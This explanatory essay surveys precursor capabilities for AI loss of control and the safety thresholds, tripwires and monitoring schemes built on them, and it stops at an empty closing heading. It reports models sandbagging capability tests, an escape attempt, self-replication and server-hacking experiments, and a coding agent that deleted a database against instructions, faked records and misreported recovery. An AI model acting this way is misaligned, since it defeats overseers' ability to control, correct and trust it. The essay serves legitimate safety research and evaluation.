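# Precursor capabilities for dangerous AI and the thresholds built on them

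## What counts as a precursor capability

In AI safety research, a precursor capability is an ability of an AI system that matters mainly for what it could lead to. For example, a program that copies itself to a second server has harmed nobody, but researchers test for this ability because it makes the program harder to switch off. Four such abilities come up most often: automated AI research (AI systems developing better AI systems); shutdown resistance (a system preventing or delaying its own shutdown); self-modification (a system changing its own code, tools, training or weights, which are the numerical parameters it learns in training); and self-replication (a system creating working copies of itself). Researchers connect all four with loss of control over AI systems and with AI progress too fast for anyone to check.

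### Loss of control and rapid capability gain

Definitions of loss of control differ in how bad things must get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic coding agent could meet this second definition and be back under control the same day. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose definition is reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down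 a model". Precursor capabilities matter because of the severe scenarios, in which there is no clear way to regain control.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways people can lose control of AI systems. In a passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition pushes companies and governments towards doing this. In an active loss of control, the systems undermine oversight, for instance by obscuring what they do or obstructing a shutdown. Somebody may have designed or instructed them to do so, or the behaviour may be an unintended result of training.

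Self-replication and shutdown resistance belong mostly to the active kind, since an institution can cede its decisions to software that has neither capability. Automated AI research bears on both kinds. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight. This difficulty can arise even if no model resists human control.

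Rapid capability gain means AI progress too fast for testing, safeguards and institutions to keep up. Its extreme form is called an intelligence explosion. A pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the Safety Report asked how likely it is that, within the next few years, AI will advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with unusual forecasting skill) gave 8%. Rapid gain could happen with systems that stay obedient throughout, and a passive loss of control could take decades, but the two are connected because fast progress leaves less time to build the safeguards that would keep the next system under control.

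### Component, early form, accelerator

The word "precursor" covers three things. A component is an ability that the outcome requires. An early form is a weaker version of a dangerous ability, one that appears sooner and so gives warning. An accelerator brings other capabilities sooner, whether or not the outcome needs it. (Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the similar phrase "precursory capabilities" a narrower meaning.)

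What a test result implies depends on the kind of precursor. If a model lacks a component, it cannot for now reach the outcome by any route that requires that component. The absence of an early form is less reassuring, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues recount in the Safety Report that models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A developer that finds an accelerator should expect models to reach all its remaining thresholds sooner than planned, even if none of them is close today.

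Self-replication is mainly a component of a broader ability to resist being shut down. A system could resist shutdown by running copies of itself elsewhere, or by launching cyberattacks on whoever is trying to regain control. Early forms of self-replication already exist. By February 2026, a model in at least one laboratory study had copied what the experimenters presented as its own code and weights to new servers, but models still could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

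Shutdown resistance is harder to classify as a precursor capability. The EU definition of loss of control includes a model that people cannot shut down, so the mild resistance seen in laboratories is best regarded as an early form of loss of control rather than a precursor to it. Shutdown resistance is also a behaviour rather than a pure skill, so a test for it measures both inclination and ability.

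Automated AI research is a precursor in different senses depending on the outcome. It is a component of rapid capability gain driven by a loop in which AI speeds up AI development, because that loop cannot run without it. For loss of control it is an accelerator, because a system does not need to be good at designing experiments to escape, but automated research would bring the skills it does need sooner. Partial automation, such as AI tools that write training code or generate training data, is the early form, and developers use it routinely. Self-modification is closely related, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 put the two in a single row of its table of capabilities, as the ability of a system to modify itself or to develop other, more capable systems. Self-modification adds a further risk, since a system able to rewrite the software around it may also be able to rewrite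 the safeguards in that software.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer defines levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each one. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a loss of control, and capability is only one of them. The system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do so. The report divides opportunity into criticality (how important the systems it touches are), access (the channels and resources it can reach, such as the internet or cloud computing) and permissions (what it is authorised to do, such as run code or make payments). A customer service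 chatbot and an agent with a cloud account might run on the same model, but only the agent could rent a machine and put a copy of the model there.

A threshold on capability therefore covers only one of the three conditions. A model below the threshold may do serious damage if somebody gives it administrator rights and no monitoring, while one above it may be safe enough inside a closed test environment. It is still reasonable to base the threshold on capability, because people can supply the propensity themselves by instructing a system to resist control, and permissions can change the day after an assessment. Propensity is also hard to measure in models that recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on the possibility of being under evaluation that the testers concluded their results could not provide reliable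 evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

Capability measurements have this problem too. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In such cases, a model's propensity to underperform makes its capability score inaccurate, and a threshold that depends on that score becomes unreliable.

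The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the minimum ability an AI needs to undermine control depends on the safeguards in place, and rises as they improve. The same test score can therefore indicate a greater risk at a company that does not watch its agents closely than at one that does.

### Two older arguments

The lists of precursors rest on two arguments much older than the models researchers now test. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent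 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition which implies that people could lose control of it.

Good assumed that machines able to improve AI would set off an intelligence explosion, and most of the later dispute is about that step. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work as the last, the interval between generations halves each time, and all the later intervals together add up to no more than the first. If every improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the intervals stay the same length and there is no explosion. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues describe the understanding of these feedback loops as minimal. Progress could be slowed by the time it takes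 to run large experiments and by the long wait researchers often face to learn whether a new algorithm has helped. The modern version of the argument requires a system to surpass people only at improving AI, rather than at everything as Good supposed, so automated AI research has its own thresholds.

The other argument concerns goals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, set it out in 2008 as a list of "basic drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) explains it by distinguishing terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve them. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any terminal goal. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee disables its off-switch because it cannot fetch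 the coffee if it is switched off. More resources and greater intelligence would also help an agent, as would keeping its present goal, since an agent with a new goal will no longer work for the old one. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and foresees an order to burn them. It might harden its hardware against tampering or make copies of itself that keep the original goal. Shutdown resistance, self-replication and self-improvement all follow from this argument without anyone having programmed them.

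The argument applies to agents that are sufficiently goal-directed, and it is unclear how far today's systems qualify. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the Singapore Consensus that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, such systems have. Hastings-Woodhouse counts an escape attempt by OpenAI's o1 model in a 2024 test as early confirmation of the argument. But the attempts occurred in a small percentage of runs, and the testers at Apollo Research had strongly prompted the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Avoiding shutdown under such a prompt may be little more than following the instruction.

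Uuk and colleagues have examined this kind of evidence more systematically. For each of 19 studies, covering eight properties relevant to loss of control, they asked whether it measures what it claims to measure, whether it covers the property's full scope, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They graded self-preservation "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the two available studies point in opposite directions. These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. No study did well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, none may ever do so, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible to run. The studies neither confirm nor refute the theoretical argument.

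Good's argument concerns capability and how it might grow, while instrumental convergence concerns propensity. The two conflict in one respect, because an agent that guards its goals has a reason not to build a smarter successor whose goals it cannot check. Neither argument covers opportunity, which depends on what deployers allow.

### The lists of 2025 and 2026

In the Safety Report of 2026, Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and call the selection non-exhaustive.

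| Capability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously: making and carrying out plans, delegating, using many tools, reaching near and distant goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including about the system's own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
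| Situational awareness | Obtaining and using information about itself, about how others can modify it, or about its surroundings (for example, that it is in a test) |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to do or believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

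Experts do not agree on which combination of these capabilities would suffice, or at what level. Of the four that come up most often, only self-replication has a row in the 2026 table. The 2025 table had ten rows, including "AI development", which the caption singled out as a capability that can enable others. The 2026 edition drops that row but still states that automating AI research can accelerate loss of control scenarios. It also drops the row for offensive cyber capabilities, which look like a component, so the change could only partly be read as keeping the components in the table and removing the capability that accelerates them.

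In the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May 2026 meeting and has contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues write that assessment can become more concrete by tracking four precursors: autonomous replication, shutdown resistance, self-proliferation (how copies spread) and scaffold self-improvement, in which a system improves the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The list omits automated AI research, though the same passage counts AI research and development among the capabilities that could undermine control. A small team can stage each of the four in a contained experiment. Such experiments provide evidence about "specific component capabilities" under a particular model, scaffold, environment, task and budget, but the Singapore Consensus does not treat them as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

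It is therefore still unclear how precursor capabilities combine, and finding out whether they do so in practice will take evidence from incidents as much as theory. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats this as the main gap in the field. Existing studies do not establish which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control rather than failing one particular test. The paper proposes simulating plausible containment failures and systematically measuring precursor capabilities before deployment. Bengio and colleagues point out in the Safety Report that even if everyone agreed on thresholds, capabilities may interact in ways that make it difficult to tell when a model has crossed one.

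## Precursory capabilities and tripwires as early-warning schemes

An early-warning scheme for AI specifies in advance what evaluators should look for and what a developer or government will do when they find it. Two such schemes appeared within weeks of each other in the winter of 2024–25. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed testing for whole capabilities that would be dangerous in themselves. Researchers at Apollo Research proposed breaking such capabilities into parts and reporting each part as it appears.

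### Karnofsky's tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X (the tripwire), the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks with similar commitments, but they had explained little about how they had chosen their thresholds.

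Karnofsky sets several criteria for a good tripwire. It needs a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm. The safeguards must be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The potential damage must be very high, with either a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might fail this criterion, since banks would respond to early cases by improving their fraud detection. The capability should also be one that could emerge fairly soon.

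The remaining criterion is that the tripwire's description should help evaluators design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for biological weapons might require a model to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could show that it was safe, and the developer should assume it may well have the capability. Evaluators can then build cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. Failing one of these tests is good evidence that a model is below the tripwire, but passing one is only weak evidence that the model has reached it.

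| Karnofsky's six candidates | Main response |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Reliable barriers to misuse by users; secure storage of the model's weights |
| Helping moderately resourced states build far more damaging weapons of this kind | The same, but strong enough to resist state-backed attempts to bypass or steal the model |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Close review, then either strict limits or wide access, so that rule-breakers gain no advantage |
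| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Assessment of the benefits to attackers and defenders before wide release or further development; strong security |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Much the same as for cyber operations |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Security against well-resourced espionage; a plan to prevent and detect power-seeking by AI; regulatory oversight and international coordination |

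Of the four most-discussed precursors, only automated AI research is on the list. A model crosses its tripwire by doing all the work of a top AI company's main capability research teams, or the equivalent, at similar total cost. AI can also cross it by causing, "by any mechanism", a dramatic acceleration in AI progress compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky estimates that the leading teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. The other five capabilities might then follow quickly, so he wants developers to prepare for a wide range of risks before a model reaches this point.

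He presents the list as a starting point for debate. None of the threat analyses behind it had been developed into a detailed public report, and he thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is weaker than the case for some of the others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

A company would probably use an automated researcher on its own projects before selling access to it, so a tripwire check at public release could come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) therefore recommends that companies run these checks before they use a model internally.

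### Apollo's precursory capabilities

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) addresses a different problem, that governments learn about new capabilities late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card describing its safety tests until August. Companies promised in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments to share details with "trusted actors", but the text did not specify which details or when.

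In this scheme, a precursory capability is a "but for" skill, one without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. This corresponds to a component, rather than an accelerator or an early form. The scheme's analogy is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of lock mechanisms, and must first be able to see or feel the vault. Good hand-eye coordination is useful in many honest jobs, so it is a weak warning sign, while lock-picking is much closer to the crime.

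Pistillo and Stix arrange precursory capabilities in zones of increasing proximity to a red line. They illustrate the method with scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's. The earliest zones cover a model's ability to reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Later zones include recognising that discovery would make its goals harder to achieve, then lying about those goals, then doing so under strong oversight. The final zone is the ability to game evaluations without anyone noticing. Evaluators can hardly rely on an evaluation to reveal that ability, so the warning has to come from earlier zones.

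A developer reports every precursory capability to a national AI safety institute (a government body that studies and tests AI models) as soon as it identifies the capability and before deployment, whatever the zone. The zone determines how securely the institute handles the report. As capabilities approach the red line, the institute could mark the information as controlled or classify it, and deal only with company staff with security clearances. Pistillo and Stix worry that leaked results could help hostile states acquire the capability, and that developers could be tempted to cut corners if they learned of a rival's progress. Institutes would also alert foreign counterparts that could protect the information.

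The paper favours safety institutes partly because most have no regulatory powers, which makes it easier for companies to be candid with them. But an institute could then receive a serious warning and have no authority to act on it.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives companies the duty to act and proposes that they replace their loosely defined thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities. If a model plausibly had one of these capabilities, the company would need a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Without a convincing safety case, the company would have to contain the risk, if necessary by pausing development or deployment. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), which announced both papers, presents this finer list as a way to get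 earlier warnings and firmer agreement among developers.

The pause depends on safety cases, but Pistillo acknowledges that no frontier company had yet published a full one. He cites an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and he suggests introducing this commitment gradually.

### Half the abilities needed to automate AI research

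Pistillo and Stix work through only the scheming example, but the same method could apply to automated AI research. An illustrative breakdown might have six parts:

| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Writing and debugging training code | Repair a training program that contains planted faults |
| Running experiments | Keep a week-long training run going through hardware failures, without help |
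| Interpreting results | Draw the right conclusions from experiment logs, some with a hidden flaw |
| Choosing experiments | Pick the most informative experiments from a set whose unpublished results the examiners know |
| Inventing methods | Find an improvement in training that still works at ten times the scale |
| Managing a project | Bring several months of research to a usable result, abandoning dead ends on the way |

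Suppose a model passes the first three tests and fails the rest. Under Karnofsky's scheme, it does not meet the condition about doing all the work, because a full substitute for the research teams would pass the tests it fails. It might still meet the condition about acceleration. If the six activities take equal time and follow one another, and the model cuts the time for three of them to almost nothing, research goes twice as fast. Whether doubling counts as "dramatic" depends on the number the developer wrote into its commitment. If the speedup is below that number, the developer is not yet required to have new safeguards, but it should be preparing them, since protecting weights against a determined state takes a long time. If the speedup is above that number, development has to wait until all the safeguards are in place.

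Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, the developer would report each of the three abilities to the safety institute when it first identified that ability. The institute would guard the reports more closely the nearer each ability was to full automation, and would alert institutes in other countries. The developer could continue its work. If any of the three abilities was on the company's agreed list, Pistillo's additional commitment would require the company to show that the model was safe, most likely by arguing that a system unable to choose experiments, invent methods or manage projects cannot automate research.

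The company's argument holds only if the missing abilities are necessary. A model with poor judgement about which experiments to run might compensate by running thousands of small ones. Good judgement would then not be a "but for" skill. Karnofsky allows for this when he notes that models may acquire abilities unlike those of human researchers and still produce a similar acceleration. His condition on the pace of progress would detect such a model, but only after the acceleration had begun.

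### Behaviour, access and degrees of control

Some researchers prefer to monitor what AI systems do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method called indications and warning in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. US intelligence services developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

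The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an objective that only looked right in training) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Level 0 is normal operation, and there are five warning levels above it. At level 1, indications appear only in research settings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same indicator, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. The description of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms fail and corrective measures do not work.

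One of the report's cases is hard to place on this scale. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, generated more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at level 2, but it also has three of the four features of level 4. Their interpretation is also uncertain, because a system trained to complete tasks might fill an empty database with plausible records without trying to protect itself.

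The method would probably also miss the half-capable research model. The closest item on the list is recursive self-improvement, which the paper treats as a future form of drift, to be detected through signs such as unlogged changes to a model. Research that a company ordered and logged would leave no such sign, however fast it went.

Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classes the database deletion as a "deviation", an event that does some harm but is easy to contain, and does not count it as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The playbook separates deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national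 risks.

Stix and colleagues arrived at these categories by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 loss of control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. They meant to grade each scenario on both severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), but used the same cost estimate for both, so the results cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can stop.

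The Playbook also sets aside capability thresholds for now. It describes a framework based on capabilities and propensities as ideal in principle, but finds disagreement over which capabilities would suffice and at what level, and no consensus on the smaller abilities that make them up. A year earlier, Pistillo and Stix, who are among its authors, had called on developers to agree on how to break capabilities down into these smaller abilities.

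Stix and colleagues instead propose controlling a system's opportunity to do harm through its deployment context (the intended use and the surroundings), its affordances (the resources and openings it has for affecting the world) and its permissions. They give AI research as an example of a high-stakes context, so the half-capable model would face restrictions whatever its test scores. Reviewers would ask whether a failure could spread to connected systems, whether the work requires internet access, and whether the model needs authority to start training runs by itself. But these restrictions conflict with much of the value of an automated researcher, which lies in its ability to run experiments without asking. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever broader access.

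*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from publicly available information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree in both severity and time. Passive loss of control can develop gradually as operators check an agent's work less carefully. On this view, control is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, and there may be no single moment when it is lost. The paper cites an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would probably not have prevented this, since rebuilding a software environment is an ordinary skill.

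Monitoring of this kind has begun. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that examined over 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. The count also depends on how many people use AI agents and what they choose to post, so it is better evidence of which kinds of behaviour occur than of how common they are. Even if loss of control is treated as a matter of degree, governments and companies still have to decide how much of it should make them act.

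### Whether the parts add up

Pistillo considers the objection that listing precursory capabilities is infeasible because researchers understand capabilities too poorly and new ones emerge too fast. International standards typically take about three years to develop. He replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and leave formal standards for later. This reasonably answers the worry about slow standard-setting, but even an agreed list could fail if the capabilities do not combine as expected or all arrive together.

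A model might pass all six research tests separately and still be unable to carry out a research project. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, and every stage must succeed, it completes all six only about 53% of the time. Counting abilities can also understate the danger, because the last few matter far more than the first few. In the earlier example, automating three of six equal stages doubled the speed of research. Automating five would multiply it by six, and automating the last would remove the limit set by human work, leaving other limits such as computing power.

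The best remedy is to test the whole task as well as its parts, which is the purpose of Karnofsky's limit evals. Tests of single abilities still provide reassurance as long as the model lacks an ability the task requires.

A sudden jump in capabilities is harder to deal with. If one model passes two of the tests and its successor passes all six, the safety institute receives the last four warnings just as it learns that the model has reached the red line. Karnofsky intends limit evals partly as a backstop for such rapid progress, but he notes that much research is hard to judge until it has run for months. A developer that kept the model out of its own research until the results came in could fall behind its competitors.

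It would be safer to secure the weights before the test and apply the Playbook's limits on access from the first day of internal use. The developer would still get little warning, but some protection would already be in place. However, it would have to pay for these precautions before any test had shown a need for them, which if-then commitments were supposed to make unnecessary.

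## Self-replication tests from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested language models for self-replication since 2023, mostly one part of the process at a time. To become an independent population of copies, a model running on one company's servers would have to obtain its own weights, find computers that can run them, pay for those computers, and keep the copies running while people try to remove them. Each step can require skill, but a model with the right opportunity can often succeed without it.

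| Step | Skill | Opportunity that can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Breaking into a protected store and moving very large files unnoticed | The weights are public, or sit in a folder the system can already read |
| Find computers | Renting servers despite identity checks, or breaking into other people's machines | Somebody has given the system a cloud account or login details |
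| Pay for them | Earning money through work or crime | The account already has funds |
| Persist | Hiding, recovering from failures, moving on before a shutdown | Nobody is looking for the copies |

Language models are harder to replicate than ordinary computer viruses because their files are so large. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed requires specialised chips with at least that much combined memory. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter reduces its size to 35 gigabytes, still more than most home computers can handle.

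The difficulty of the first step, obtaining the weights, also varies greatly between models. Some developers publish their weights, so getting them only requires downloading a file. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so the difficulty depends on the company's security.

### The 2023 definition

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) applies it to systems that can do four things without help: make money; use money or other resources to get more computing power; install their own weights and scaffold on new machines and improve themselves; and recognise when a strategy is failing and change it. The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights,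 so that the threshold would still be useful if a human thief had already leaked the model.

Their experiment is now dated, but later tests follow its design. Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each attempted 12 tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to use a phishing email to obtain the university login of a student who had consented to the test. Human overseers intercepted every email. When a model refused to continue, the overseers rewrote its refusal as agreement, because the experiment was meant to measure ability rather than willingness.

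The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues judged the failed tasks considerably easier than real replication and concluded that the agents were far from capable of it. They did not draw the same conclusion about the next generation of models. They also expected that further training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training did not target replication.

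### RepliBench and the rise from 5% to 60%

In 2025 Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 evaluations that test separate skills, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute groups these skills under obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. The 2023 definition took obtaining the weights for granted.

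The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto the computers and keep access to them. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, which helps explain why models could score well at obtaining computing power but still be unreliable at passing identity checks in early 2026.

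A hypothetical system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four steps would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. If it could try ten times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether failed attempts raise an alarm, which a table of success rates does not show.

These scores also concern ability only. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

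### The Fudan experiments

A few months before RepliBench appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI was already past the danger point. They tested two models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They told each model to replicate itself as a running instance on the same machine, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, an agent responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down the one that was running its own model.

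In a second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated software environment, on the same physical server. The abstract and main results report that 11 models succeeded at least once, though other passages say nine. The best two, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, each succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3.

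Models with higher general ability succeeded more often (the correlation was 0.69). Ten trials are enough to show that several models could do the task but too few to rank individual models, since 7 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%.

Pan and colleagues argue that the task crosses a red line, citing the risk policies of leading companies and international statements, including one agreed in Beijing that opposes AI systems able to copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. But the policies' thresholds required more than copying. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, as quoted in the 2025 paper, a model reached the highest risk level if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, escape through the security then in use, or carry out AI research fully autonomously. The Fudan experiments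 did not test any of these abilities.

The experimenters supplied most of what a system would otherwise need to find for itself, including the weights, computers and electricity. In 2024, each agent started in a folder that held its weights, its code and the scripts for launching both, on a machine with enough chips to run two copies. In 2025, the prompt included login details for an imitation cloud service, which provided the new container as soon as the agent used them. The agents still had to install missing software, transfer the files, start the programs correctly and recover from errors, sometimes over more than 30 steps. This takes the same engineering skill an administrator uses to move a service to a new server. A copy had to run only until it answered a tester's greeting.

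On the open internet, the same system would have to move tens or hundreds of gigabytes past network monitoring and find a machine with suitable chips. It would then have to pay a monthly bill or use someone else's expensive hardware without the owner noticing that it had slowed down. Pan and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2024 and left the question of how a system would acquire resources to future work. In their later paper, they reply that people increasingly give agents access to other devices for convenience, and that agents may come across passwords by accident. This is a reasonable argument that opportunities will arise, but it does not show that a copy would last once somebody started looking for it.

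The Fudan experiments improved on earlier ones in two ways. Their agents copied their own weights, so each copy could in principle replicate again, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked their models to install a small substitute model. Pan and colleagues also published the design of their scaffold, while the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Pan and colleagues believe the companies underestimated their models, but differences between the tasks may explain the different results just as well. One OpenAI task involved building a service that checked users through the Bitcoin network, and a model could fail at that and still be able to copy its own files.

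### Replication by hacking

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported an experiment in which the agents had to gain access to the new machine themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes three Qwen models with published weights, the largest with 122 billion parameters. Each broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of itself there, including the weights, the software that runs them and the scaffold. The copies then did the same to further servers, and one chain reached three servers in succession. The earlier Fudan tests did not include a break-in or a chain of copies that depended on one.

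A system that can break into suitable machines needs neither an account nor an income, so it can avoid the identity checks and payments that had looked like serious obstacles. It is limited instead by the number of poorly defended machines that have the right chips. A test on a deliberately vulnerable server provides little evidence of how many such machines exist. It also provides little evidence of whether a copy could persist if nobody tries to remove it during the test.

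*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tests persistence more directly. It grades models separately on making a working copy and on how well replication persists across different computing environments. The models faced significant obstacles to persistent replication, including losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of an agent's services to free up resources. In another scenario, the agent's job is to spread user requests over enough running copies of a model. Starting more copies is part of that job, as it is for much cloud software, so it is a warning sign only if the agent exceeds its quota or hides what it has started.

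There is less evidence on the "adaptation" half of the 2023 definition. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied a more biological form of reproduction, in which offspring can differ from the parent. Small language models reproduced by copying their weights with random changes, by training a new model on their own output, or by producing a "genome" from which to train one. Selection improved the models over generations and adapted them to narrow tasks. It also favoured lower mutation rates, and a model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may end its evolution.

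Teaching offspring in this way is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model, so a population of escaped large models would probably consist of near-identical copies for now. That would help defenders, because a method that detected one copy would likely detect the others.

### METR's rogue replication model and its critics

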